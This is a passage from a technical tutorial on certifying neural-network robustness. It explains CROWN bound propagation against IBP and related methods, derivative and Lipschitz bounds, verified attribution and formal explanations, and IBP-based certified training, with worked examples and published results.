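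In matrix form, CROWN keeps a row of coefficients A and a constant d such that m ≥ A·h + d. A⁺ holds the positive entries of A and A⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Each neuron has a lower line s_L·z + t_L and an upper line s_U·z + t_U. Step 2 replaces A with A⁺s_L + A⁻s_U, multiplied entry by entry, and adds A⁺·t_L + A⁻·t_U to d. Step 3 adds A·b to d and replaces A with A·W. The same procedure with the two lines swapped gives an upper bound on the margin.

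This method is sound because replacing an output with a line can lower the right-hand side but never raise it, and replacing a pre-activation with its formula leaves it unchanged. The final linear function is therefore at or below the true margin for every input in the perturbation set. As with IBP, this assumes exact arithmetic.

Li and colleagues compare CROWN to backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training. Both work from the output back to the input, multiplying by each layer's weights. Backpropagation uses the slope of each activation function at one input, whereas CROWN uses the slopes of lines that bound the function over a range of inputs.

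### The minimum over the perturbation set

Step 5 has a closed form. Let x0 be the centre of the perturbation set. When every coordinate can move by up to ε, the minimum of A·x + d is

A·x0 + d − ε(|A1| + |A2| + …).

The worst input lowers every coordinate with a positive coefficient and raises every coordinate with a negative one.

CROWN also covers perturbation sets of other shapes. An ℓp norm measures the size of a change as the p-th root of the sum of its coordinates' absolute values, each raised to the power p. This is ordinary distance for p = 2, the total change over all coordinates for p = 1, and, in the limit p = ∞, the largest change in any coordinate, which gives the usual box. If the perturbation set contains every change of ℓp size up to ε, the minimum of A·x + d is A·x0 + d − ε‖A‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and ℓq is called the dual norm of ℓp. For coefficients (3, 4), the subtracted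 term is 7ε for the box, 5ε for ordinary distance and 4ε for total change. IBP has to put a box around a round perturbation set or treat the first layer specially.

### What the linear bound gains on the small network

Up to ε = 0.25, both neurons are stable, both pairs of lines are exact, and the substitution gives m = 1 + 2·x2. Its minimum, 1 − 2ε, is the true value. CROWN is exact at any network depth when every ReLU is stable, because it takes absolute values only after multiplying the signed weight matrices.

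Beyond 0.25, both neurons are unstable and u is larger than |l|, so a = 1. The upper line has slope s = (0.5 + 2ε)/(4ε), which lies between 0.5 and 1, and the substitution gives

m ≥ (1 − s)·x1 + (1 + s)·x2 + 1 + s·l.

The right-hand side equals 1.25 − ε at the centre. The absolute values of the two coefficients add up to 2, so the minimum is 1.25 − 3ε.

| ε | IBP | CROWN | True minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
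| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | −0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

CROWN's bound reaches zero at ε = 5/12, or about 0.417. That is its certified radius on this network, compared with 0.25 for IBP and a true radius of 0.5.

The remaining error comes only from the unstable neurons. At ε = 0.3, CROWN's linear function is lowest at the input (0.2, −0.3), where the true margin is 0.5. There z1 = −0.1, so the lower line gives h1 = −0.1 instead of 0, and the upper line gives h2 = 0.55 instead of 0.5. Together these errors put CROWN's lower bound at 0.35, which is 0.15 below the true margin at that input.

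### Where the pre-activation bounds come from

CROWN needs l and u for each neuron before it can draw that neuron's lines. The first layer's pre-activations are affine functions of the input, so their ranges over the perturbation set can be computed exactly. For later layers, full CROWN treats each neuron as if it were an output of the network. It runs a backward pass from that neuron to the input, once for the lower limit and once for the upper, using the lines already drawn for the earlier layers. It then draws the lines for the new layer and moves to the next.

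These passes account for most of the computation. If a network has K layers of n neurons each, a pass from layer k carries n rows of coefficients, one per neuron, back through up to k weight matrices. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations, so the pass takes about k·n³, and the total over all K layers grows as K²n³. Zhang and colleagues write this as O(m²n³), where m is the number of layers. An ordinary forward pass grows as K·n², so CROWN takes about K·n times as many operations, ignoring constant factors. For four layers of 1,024 neurons, that is about 4,000 times as many. The total is still polynomial, while exact methods take exponential time in the worst case.

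A faster scheme, CROWN-IBP, uses IBP to compute the pre-activation bounds for all hidden layers and runs a CROWN pass only from the margin. With ten classes, that pass carries nine rows of coefficients instead of n, so the computation per margin grows only as K·n². CROWN-IBP was designed for training, which requires new bounds at every step.

On the small network, CROWN-IBP gives the same answer as full CROWN because the only hidden layer is the first one. The two would differ if the margin m fed into another ReLU neuron, h3 = ReLU(m). At ε = 0.3, IBP gives m a range from −0.1 to 2.1, so h3 would be unstable. Full CROWN gives a range from 0.35 to 1.65, so h3 would be stable and need no approximation. The upper bound on h3 would be 2.1 with IBP, 1.67 with CROWN-IBP and 1.65 with full CROWN, and its true maximum is 1.6. The two CROWN bounds are close here, but in a deep network, looser ranges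 make more neurons unstable and widen the gap between the lines around each unstable neuron.

Implementations can also mix the two sources. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a program that runs IBP first, then runs hidden-layer CROWN passes only for the neurons that IBP leaves unstable. If IBP shows that a ReLU neuron is always on, the neuron's relaxation is the exact line h = z, which tighter limits would not improve.

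For stable neurons, IBP's relaxation is as tight as CROWN's, but its bounds can be looser, although LeCates and Wu say the bounds are equally tight. At ε = 0.2, for example, IBP bounds the small network's margin between 0.2 and 1.8, while CROWN bounds it between 0.6 and 1.4. A ReLU applied to this margin would always be on in both cases, since both lower bounds are positive.

### Cases where IBP is tighter

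For some quantities, CROWN's bounds are looser than IBP's. At ε = 0.3, the lower line for h1 is h1 ≥ z1, and z1 can be as low as −0.1. CROWN's lower bound for h1 is therefore −0.1, although a ReLU output is never negative. IBP gives the exact lower bound, 0.

If a network's margin were h1 + 0.05, IBP would prove it positive with a lower bound of 0.05, while CROWN's lower bound of −0.05 would leave the case undecided. CROWN's bound h ≥ z has a smaller average error than h ≥ 0 over the range from −0.1 to 1.1, but it is looser where h1 is smallest.

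Choosing a = 0 for every unstable neuron would prevent this. The region between CROWN's two lines would then lie inside IBP's rectangle, so CROWN's bound could never be worse than IBP's. But on the small network, CROWN would also lose its entire advantage over IBP. The lower line h1 ≥ 0 doesn't depend on z1, so nothing can cancel x1, and the bound on the margin at ε = 0.3 falls from 0.35 to −0.10, the same as IBP's.

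An implementation can instead compute both the IBP and CROWN bounds and keep the tighter one for each neuron. Both are sound, so the true value lies in the overlap of the two ranges. Running IBP as well adds little computation.

### Fast-Lin, Wong and Kolter's bound, and DeepPoly

CROWN was one of several similar methods that appeared within about a year. Tsui-Wei Weng, Huan Zhang and colleagues published its direct predecessor, Fast-Lin, earlier in 2018. Fast-Lin also substitutes lines backwards, but it handles only ReLU and always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper line, a = u/(u − l). This makes it a special case of CROWN, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Because Fast-Lin's lines are parallel, the upper and lower bounds on an output share one set of coefficients, whereas CROWN has to compute two, which probably explains most of its extra running time.

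CROWN's choice of slope leaves less area between the lower line and the ReLU, but a smaller area does not guarantee a better bound. On the small network at ε = 0.3, the area is 0.005 with CROWN's slope and 0.055 with Fast-Lin's. Fast-Lin's bound on the margin is still slightly higher, at 0.358 against CROWN's 0.35, and its certified radius is 0.445 against CROWN's 0.417. Fast-Lin gives both neurons the same slope, so x1 cancels completely in the difference. With CROWN's slopes of 1 and 0.917, a little of x1 remains. CROWN sets each neuron's slope separately, without accounting for how the errors combine, so later versions of the method optimise the slopes.

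Eric Wong and Zico Kolter started from linear programming. For an unstable neuron, the three conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph between l and u. Replacing every ReLU with its triangle turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear programme. Solving a linear programme for every neuron is slow, so Wong and Kolter use the dual, a maximisation problem in which every permitted solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. They construct one such solution directly, with a backward pass through the network that uses the same slope u/(u − l) as Fast-Lin.

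Given the same pre-activation bounds, neither Fast-Lin nor CROWN can give a tighter bound than the full linear programme, because every linear bound they use also holds throughout the triangle. On the small network at ε = 0.3, the linear programme's minimum is 0.358, so Fast-Lin's slope happens to be the best possible there.

DeepPoly comes from abstract interpretation, the theory behind AI2 and DiffAI. It replaces the box with a shape defined by one linear lower bound, one linear upper bound and an interval for each neuron. It computes the interval by substituting the linear bounds backwards through the network. LeCates and Wu treat the CROWN and DeepPoly analyses as equivalent. The two differ mainly in vocabulary and in the research communities that use them.

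### The 2018 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on fully connected ReLU networks already trained for the work on Fast-Lin. They gave both methods the same 100 randomly chosen test images and the same rival classes. They skipped misclassified images and restricted every method to a single processor thread.

For each image, they looked for the largest ε at which CROWN could prove that the predicted class still scores higher than one other class. This radius has no general formula, because l and u depend on ε and the lines depend on l and u, so they used a binary search, increasing ε after each successful proof and decreasing it after each failure.

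The table gives their results for ℓ∞ perturbations (the usual box) and randomly chosen rivals. "4×[1024]" means four layers: three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each and a final layer that produces the class scores. The last column gives the average size of the smallest change an attack found that moved an image into the rival class.

| Network | Fast-Lin radius | CROWN radius | Gain | Seconds per image, Fast-Lin | Seconds per image, CROWN | Attack |
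| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST 2×[1024] | 0.03083 | 0.03353 | 9% | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.129 |
| MNIST 4×[1024] | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 1.53 | 3.57 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10 5×[2048] | 0.00170 | 0.00212 | 25% | 19.6 | 36.7 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10 7×[1024] | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 8.98 | 16.7 | 0.022 |

CROWN certified a larger average radius than Fast-Lin on every network, and its advantage was greater on the deeper ones. The paper reports similar gains for ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations. On all but the smallest network, CROWN took about twice as long as Fast-Lin (2.3 times as long on MNIST 4×[1024] and 1.9 times on CIFAR-10 7×[1024]). The two methods differ mainly in the slope of the lower line, so these results are good evidence that the adaptive slope helps on typical networks, even though it does slightly worse on the small example above.

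Older bounds did far worse. One simple approach bounds how much each layer can stretch a change in its input, then multiplies these bounds together. On MNIST 4×[1024], this certified an average radius of about 0.00001. Fast-Lip, another method by the developers of Fast-Lin, bounds how fast the output can change near the given input, and it reached 0.00264.

The gap between CROWN's radius and the attacks' results is much larger than CROWN's gain over Fast-Lin. On MNIST 4×[1024], the attack needed changes 13 times as large as CROWN's radius. The true average radius lies between the two, but these results don't show where. On the two-layer network, the attack's changes were only about 4 times as large, so CROWN's bounds probably loosen with depth, though less quickly than IBP's.

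The radii are also small in absolute terms. If pixel values span a range of 1, as is usual, adjacent pixel values in an 8-bit image differ by 1/255, or about 0.0039. The CIFAR-10 radius of 0.00169 is less than half of that, so a proof at this radius covers no 8-bit image other than the original.

The radius also depends on the rival class. When Zhang and colleagues used the class with the second-highest score instead of a random one, the average radius on MNIST 4×[1024] fell from 0.00997 to 0.00861. Certifying the whole prediction requires a radius that holds against every other class, so the average full certified radius can be at most 0.00861.

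On smaller networks, Reluplex and exact solution of the linear programmes were both orders of magnitude slower than CROWN. A variant tested on two-layer networks replaces the straight lower line with a parabola and keeps the upper line straight. With suitable parabolas, finding the bound's minimum is a convex problem, which has no false minima, and gradient descent usually solved it within a few iterations. If the descent stopped early, it would return a value above the true minimum of the parabolic bound, and the result might not be sound.

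The largest network, CIFAR-10 6×[2048], has more than 10,000 hidden neurons. CROWN took 49 seconds per image on its ReLU version, 60 seconds on a tanh version and 58 seconds on a version with arctan, another S-shaped function, so the curved activation functions added only about 20% to the running time. The average radius was 0.00114 for ReLU and 0.00055 for both tanh and arctan. We can't conclude from this that CROWN's lines fit tanh less well than ReLU, because the three networks have different weights and may differ in robustness.

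## What CROWN's coefficients say about sensitivity

The coefficients of CROWN's linear lower bound show how much of the margin each input could use up. For the small network at ε = 0.3, the bound is

m ≥ 0.083·x1 + 1.917·x2 + 0.908.

### Dividing the margin among the inputs

At the centre (0.5, 0), the right-hand side is 0.95, while the true margin is 1. The 0.05 gap is entirely relaxation error, because the inputs have not been perturbed. Moving each input away from the centre can lower the bound by at most ε times the absolute value of its coefficient.

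| Item | Margin |
| --- | --- |
| True margin at the centre | 1.000 |
| Relaxation error at the centre | −0.050 |
| Variation in x1 (0.3 × 0.083) | −0.025 |
| Variation in x2 (0.3 × 1.917) | −0.575 |
| Guaranteed margin | 0.350 |

Nearly all of the possible loss comes from x2. For an image classifier, CROWN gives one coefficient per pixel, and sorting the pixels by the size of their coefficients ranks them by how much each contributes to the possible loss. The ranking takes almost no extra computation, because CROWN computes the coefficients anyway.

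Each input's share is an estimate of how much that input alone can lower the margin. If only x1 varies, z1 and z2 stay equal and the true margin stays at 1. If only x2 varies, the margin can fall to 0.4. The true reductions are therefore 0 and 0.6, so CROWN's share is slightly too large for x1 and slightly too small for x2. The relaxation changes the linear function's slope as well as lowering the function, so some of the relaxation's error ends up in the inputs' shares.

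The same arithmetic gives each input its own tolerance, which can prove the prediction constant over part of a region when the proof for the whole region fails. At ε = 0.45, CROWN's bound is −0.10, so the proof fails for the whole square. The linear function equals 0.8 at the centre, and its coefficients are 0.222 for x1 and 1.778 for x2. Letting x1 vary by the full 0.45 lowers the function by at most 0.1. That leaves 0.7 for x2, which can then move by anything less than 0.7/1.778, or about 0.394. The prediction is therefore constant over the rectangle defined by these two tolerances. Running CROWN again on the rectangle gives tighter pre-activation bounds, and repeating this raises the tolerance for x2 to about 0.406, compared with a true limit of 0.5.

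These tolerances hold only inside the box for which CROWN computed the relaxation. At the input (1.5, −0.51), far outside the box for ε = 0.3, the linear function for that box gives 0.056, but the true margin is −0.02. The upper line for h2 is valid only up to z2 = 1.1, and here z2 is 2.01.

### Coefficients of a bound, not of the network

One network has many valid linear bounds, because the slope of each lower line is a choice. Here are three slopes for h1 at ε = 0.3, with the upper line for h2 unchanged:

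| Slope for h1 | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Guaranteed margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (CROWN) | 0.083 | 1.917 | 0.025 | 0.575 | 0.350 |
| 0.917 (Fast-Lin) | 0 | 1.833 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.358 |
| 0 | −0.917 | 0.917 | 0.275 | 0.275 | −0.100 |

With slope 0, the two inputs look equally important, and the coefficient of x1 is negative. The result of ranking the inputs by their coefficients therefore depends on the relaxation, and a loose relaxation can produce a misleading ranking.

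The coefficients don't bound the network's derivatives either. Within the box for ε = 0.3, the derivative of the margin with respect to x1 is 0 where both neurons are on, 1 where only h1 is on, and −1 where only h2 is on. Near the corner (0.2, −0.3), raising x1 lowers the margin at a rate of 1, although CROWN's coefficient for x1 is slightly positive. To guarantee how fast the margin can change with an input, we need to bound the derivatives.

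### Bounds on the derivatives

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, so for a single margin it has one row. When every input can move by up to ε, the margin changes by at most ε times L, where L is the largest sum of the derivatives' absolute values at any point in the perturbation set. L is a local Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change within a region. If L holds within radius R and the margin at the centre is m0, the prediction cannot change within any radius smaller than both R and m0/L.

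For the small network, let g1 and g2 be the slopes of the two ReLUs, each 0 or 1. The margin's derivatives are g1 − g2 with respect to x1 and g1 + g2 with respect to x2. At ε = 0.3 both neurons are unstable, so interval arithmetic bounds the derivatives by [−1, 1] and [0, 2]. With these bounds, their absolute values sum to at most 3, which proves that the margin is at least 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1. CROWN proves that it is at least 0.35. The interval bounds are loose because the derivative in x2 reaches 2 only when both neurons are on, and then the derivative in x1 is 0.

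In a deeper network, the Jacobian is a product of all the weight matrices, with the activation slopes multiplied in between. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) bounds every entry of this product. It uses pre-activation bounds from CROWN or a similar method to limit each slope. The slope is 1 for a ReLU that is always on, 0 for one that is always off, and anything from 0 to 1 for an unstable one.

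Multiplying these ranges layer by layer would lose cancellations, as IBP does. RecurJac avoids some of that loss by working backwards and looking for derivatives of known sign. If the output's derivative with respect to a hidden neuron is certainly positive, the sign of the incoming weight determines whether the neuron's lowest or highest slope is the worst case. RecurJac fixes the slope at that value and merges the weights on either side of the neuron. Doing this for all such neurons leaves the Jacobian of a network with one layer fewer, and RecurJac applies the same procedure to it. It uses plain intervals only where the sign is uncertain.

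The Lipschitz constants from RecurJac were up to two orders of magnitude smaller than those from an older method, Fast-Lip. On a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds per constant on one processor core, while Fast-Lip took 2.4 seconds. A version of RecurJac that works forwards from the input sometimes gave slightly tighter bounds but took hours.

Smaller constants gave larger certified radii. On a four-layer MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, the average radius against the second-highest class was 0.0735 with RecurJac and 0.0423 with Fast-Lip. On an ordinarily trained three-layer network, it was 0.0226 with RecurJac and 0.0180 with Fast-Lip. These experiments did not include a direct comparison with CROWN's radii.

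Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh got these radii by using the fact that the Lipschitz constant is smaller close to the centre. They divide the distance into steps and add up the possible change over each step, instead of applying the largest constant to the whole distance. This also helps on the small network, where L is 2 up to a radius of 0.25, where both neurons are stable, and 3 beyond it. At ε = 0.3 the margin can therefore fall by at most 0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.65, which leaves at least 0.35. CROWN gives the same bound on this network at this radius and every larger one.

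Jacobian bounds can also prove that a region has no stationary point, a place where every derivative is zero. On MNIST networks of two to ten layers, the average radius of the regions proven to have none shrank steadily with depth. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh take this as a sign that the smallest adversarial change is harder to find in deeper networks. The trend may also come from their bounds, which loosen with depth.

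Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, apply CROWN's method to the Jacobian itself. They write the calculation of the derivatives as a second network attached to the first, then substitute linear bounds backwards through it. (At zero, where ReLU has no derivative, they allow every slope from 0 to 1.)

The new difficulty is bounding the product of an unstable neuron's slope g and the derivative J from later layers. If J lies between −1.5 and 1.5, interval bounds allow g·J to be anywhere in that range for every value of J. Shi and colleagues instead use the lines 0.5·J − 0.75 and 0.5·J + 0.75, which are half as far apart. They prove that no other pair of lines is tighter, and that RecurJac is the special case of their method that uses interval bounds at this step.

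The table compares average Lipschitz constants over 100 test images. The simplest method again multiplies the layers' stretch limits together.

| Network | Layer bounds multiplied | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million |
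| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 |

The constants are still large, despite the large improvement. If a margin had a Lipschitz constant of one million, even a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of only 0.00001. It is unclear how far these constants exceed the true ones, because exact methods work only on tiny networks. On a synthetic problem with 32 neurons per layer, the exact constant was 12.13, and Shi and colleagues' method gave 12.28. With 128 neurons per layer, the exact solver had reached an upper bound of only 457 after 1,000 seconds, while their method gave 35.7 in 7 seconds.

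They can also split unstable neurons, as Reluplex does. Splitting h1 alone makes the small network's constant exact. If h1 is on, the derivatives are 1 − g2 and 1 + g2, which add up to 2. If h1 is off, they are −g2 and g2, whose absolute values add up to at most 2. So L = 2, which proves a margin of 0.4, the true minimum. On the fully connected MNIST network, about a minute of splitting reduced the average constant from 688 to 397, but on the convolutional one it reduced it only from 5,473 to 5,459.

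Derivative bounds can prove that the output always rises with a given input, which CROWN's coefficients cannot do. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person has a high income and varied one feature at a time over its full range. They proved that the network's confidence in a high income always rises with weekly working hours for 98 of 100 people, with years of education for 58 and with age for 40. RecurJac's bounds proved this for 95, 55 and 32 people, respectively. For the other people, the bounds did not determine the direction, so the output may still always rise.

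### Importance scores based on bounds

Attribution methods score each input feature by its importance to a prediction. Many test only a sample of altered inputs and can miss the alterations that matter most. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, introduce EVA, which replaces the sample with bounds over the whole perturbation set. EVA computes an upper limit on how far any other class's score can exceed the predicted class's score. It then fixes a group of pixels at their original values and computes the limit again. The group's importance is the resulting drop in the limit.

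Fel and colleagues bound the two scores separately, but the idea also works with CROWN's bound on the margin. In the small network at ε = 0.3, the guaranteed margin is 0.35 with both inputs free, 0.40 with x1 fixed and 1 with x2 fixed. The importance scores are therefore 0.05 for x1 and 0.65 for x2. The true minima would give 0 and 0.60, so x1's score comes entirely from relaxation error.

EVA's limits are proved, but its importance score is a heuristic, because the difference between two upper limits is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true drop. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the limits are also unproved, because Fel and colleagues start the bound propagation from a late layer whose ranges they estimate by sampling, and those ranges may be too narrow.

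The EVA paper concludes that tighter bounds give better explanations, and its MNIST results mostly agree. One measure tracks how the predicted class's score falls as the highest-ranked pixels are replaced; lower is better. EVA scored 0.148 with IBP, 0.115 with CROWN and 0.089 with a combination of IBP, CROWN and a forward linear method. The best of the other attribution methods scored 0.185. However, the forward linear method alone had much tighter bounds than IBP but did slightly worse than it on all four of the paper's measures.

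Good scores on such measures don't guarantee that an explanation helps anyone. Fel's thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports that attribution methods helped users identify biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones.

Another popular score is the Shapley value, or SHAP value, which comes from game theory. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the network's average output when those features keep their values from the input being explained and the others are filled in from background data. The SHAP value of feature i is a weighted average of the change in v(S) from adding i to S, taken over all sets S without i. With n features there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such sets, so practitioners usually estimate the average from a sample of them.

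*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed limits on a feature's SHAP value. It represents a set of features as a mask, with 1 for each included feature and 0 for each excluded one. If some entries can range from 0 to 1, one mask covers a whole group of sets, and CROWN-IBP bounds the output for all of them at once. A simple formula gives the total weight of the sets in a group, so weighting each group's limits and adding them up bounds the SHAP value. The algorithm then splits a group by including a feature in one half and excluding it from the other, and repeats until the limits are tight enough.

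The limits are sound at every stage, and with enough time they meet at the exact value. The heuristics for choosing which group and feature to split next affect only the running time. The proof applies to the SHAP value as defined, including the choice of background data, and doesn't show that this is the right measure of importance.

On an MNIST network with the image divided into 64 squares, the algorithm found exact values in 34 seconds, although there are more than 10¹⁹ sets. Boetius and colleagues explain that the output was constant over many groups of sets, so the algorithm could settle each group at once. Results on tabular data varied more. Listing every set was faster for up to about a million sets. Beyond that, the listing program ran out of memory, while the new algorithm reached exact values for up to 2²⁵ sets. On a sonar dataset with 60 features, it brought the limits to within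 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds but did not reach 1% in ten minutes. It did not find tight limits on three datasets with fewer features.

### Inputs that can be left free

A formal explanation identifies a set of features without using scores. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls the set sufficient if fixing those features at their original values guarantees the prediction, however the other features vary within the perturbation set. Fixing every feature is always sufficient, so the aim is to fix as few as possible.

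At ε = 0.52, the small network's prediction can change if both inputs vary. If x2 stays at 0, the margin is always 1, so x2 alone is a sufficient explanation. If only x1 stays fixed, the input (0.5, −0.52) gives a margin of −0.02, so x1 alone is not sufficient. The explanation we find also depends on the proof method. With x2 fixed, CROWN guarantees a margin of about 0.98, but IBP's bound is −0.02, so a search based on IBP would keep both inputs fixed. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) avoids this by using interval bounds only to simplify the constraints, then using an exact solver to determine whether an input can be left out.

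*VeriX* (2022) introduced a search of this kind for neural networks. The basic procedure frees one input at a time and leaves it free for the rest of the search only if a verifier proves that the prediction still cannot change. VeriX+, from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), uses binary search to free inputs in batches. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a similar search that often starts with the least important inputs.

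If the verifier is complete and never times out, the resulting set of fixed inputs is provably sufficient and minimal, meaning that freeing any one of them would allow the prediction to change. The search order is heuristic, and a different order can lead to a smaller set. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which fixing x2 and x3 is minimal, but fixing x1 alone is also enough.

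Testing inputs separately and then freeing all those that pass is unsound. Suppose the margin is 1 − a − b, and a and b can each rise from 0 to 0.6. Freeing either one leaves a margin of at least 0.4, but freeing both can lower it to −0.2. FAME avoids this by using CROWN's coefficients to calculate each input's share, the most that input can lower the linear bound. Since the bound holds when all the inputs vary together, any group whose shares add up to less than the bound at the centre can be freed at once. In the small network at ε = 0.52, the bound at the centre is 0.73 and the shares are 0.135 for x1 and 0.905 for x2, so FAME's test would free x1 and keep x2 fixed after a single CROWN computation.

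With more than two classes, each rival has its own linear bound and margin to divide, and finding the largest group of inputs that can vary within all the margins is NP-hard. FAME instead builds the group greedily, repeatedly adding the input whose largest share of any rival's margin is smallest. It then recomputes the bounds with fewer inputs allowed to vary, which may let it free more. The greedy choice affects only the size of the explanation, which the linear bounds still prove sufficient. The explanation is minimal only with respect to CROWN, so an exact solver may free more inputs.

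Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on MNIST and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs:

| Network | VeriX+: inputs fixed | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: inputs fixed | FAME: seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

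FAME was faster on all four networks and found smaller explanations on three, even though VeriX+ uses an exact solver. VeriX+ can still end at a larger minimal set because it frees its inputs in a different order. When Boumazouza and colleagues ran VeriX+ on FAME's results, it reduced the average explanation size for the convolutional MNIST network from 122 to 114 and barely changed the others.

On larger networks, the verifier often times out, and the basic search then keeps the input fixed as if it mattered. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) distinguishes these undecided inputs from those shown to matter. It labels an input "invariant" if the verifier proves it can be free, "counterfactual" if freeing it leads to a counterexample with a different prediction, and "unknown" if the verifier reaches no decision. Unknown inputs stay free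 in later queries, which gives attacks more room to find a counterexample.

They illustrate this with a network that has nine inputs. The standard search fixes inputs 6, 7 and 9, but it finds a counterexample only for input 6 because the verifier times out on the other two. The new search labels input 7 unknown and leaves it free, then finds counterexamples for inputs 8 and 9. The standard search had proved that input 8 could be left free, but with input 7 fixed. Both results are correct because the proof and the counterexample concern different sets of free inputs. An input's label therefore depends on the search order and the time limit as well as on the network.

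## Networks trained so that interval bounds suffice

IBP proves little about an ordinarily trained network, but its bounds depend on the weights, so training can tighten them. Gowal and colleagues do this by including the bounds in the training loss.

### Training on worst-case scores

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, ln(1 + e^(−m1) + e^(−m2) + …), where m1, m2 and so on are the correct class's margins over its rivals. The loss falls whenever a margin rises. Gowal and colleagues compute a second loss from worst-case scores, in which the correct class gets the lowest score that IBP allows and every rival gets the highest. No input in the perturbation set has lower margins than these, so the second loss is at least as large as the true worst loss over the set. They minimise a weighted sum:

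κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (worst-case loss).

IBP consists of matrix multiplications, absolute values and activation functions, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of both terms. For the small network at ε = 0.3, the margin at the centre is 1, which gives an ordinary loss of 0.31. IBP's lower bound of −0.10 on the margin gives a worst-case loss of 0.74. With κ = ½, the total is 0.53.

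Training at the full radius from the start tends to fail, because the boxes around a randomly initialised network are extremely wide. Gowal and colleagues begin with ε = 0 and κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and slowly raise ε to its target while lowering κ to ½. In their tests, the gradual increase in ε was necessary. They also found that training at a larger radius than the test radius can help. Their MNIST results for test radii of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 all came from one network trained at ε = 0.4.

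Changing one weight of the small network shows the effect. Let w be the weight of x1 in both hidden neurons, which has been 1 so far, so that z1 = w·x1 + x2 and z2 = w·x1 − x2. At ε = 0.3 and for w between 0 and 1.5, IBP's lower bound on the margin is 0.7 − 0.8w, so gradient descent on the worst-case loss reduces w. The bound becomes positive once w falls below 0.875 and reaches 0.70 at w = 0, where it equals the true minimum. This change in the network lets IBP decide a case that it had left undecided.

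At w = 0 the first input no longer has an influence. If w falls further to −1.5, both neurons are off and the margin is 1 throughout the perturbation set. With only one training input, nothing counteracts this drift towards a constant answer. A real training set has inputs from other classes that do counteract it, but training still favours simpler functions.

### How close IBP comes to an exact solver

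Gowal and colleagues measured *verified error*, the share of test images that are misclassified or lack a proof (100% minus the verified accuracy). They computed it with IBP alone and again with their time-limited exact solver. The attack column gives the error under PGD, and the true worst-case error lies between the PGD error and the solver's figure.

| Test set and radius | Ordinary error | Attack | Exact solver | IBP alone |
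| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% | 2.92% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.48% | 4.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | 8.21% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.66% | 10.34% | 14.88% | 15.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% | 55.88% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% | 68.44% |

On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, the exact solver proves the network robust on only 16 more images out of 10,000 than IBP does. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the difference is 590 images, so IBP is not always enough even after this training.

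The CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 needs a correction. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that, according to Gowal and colleagues, the 68.44% required an extra loss on PGD's inputs. Without that loss, the verified error rose to 73.52% with IBP and 72.91% with the solver, so IBP still came close to the solver.

IBP training is also fast. On the smallest MNIST network, an epoch (one pass through the training images) took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 seconds with IBP training, and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training, which trains on the worst inputs that PGD finds. A scaled-up version of Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes per epoch. At ε = 0.3, its verified error was 26.92%, against 8.05% for IBP training. Wong and Kolter's method did better only on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where its best published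 verified error was 46.11%.

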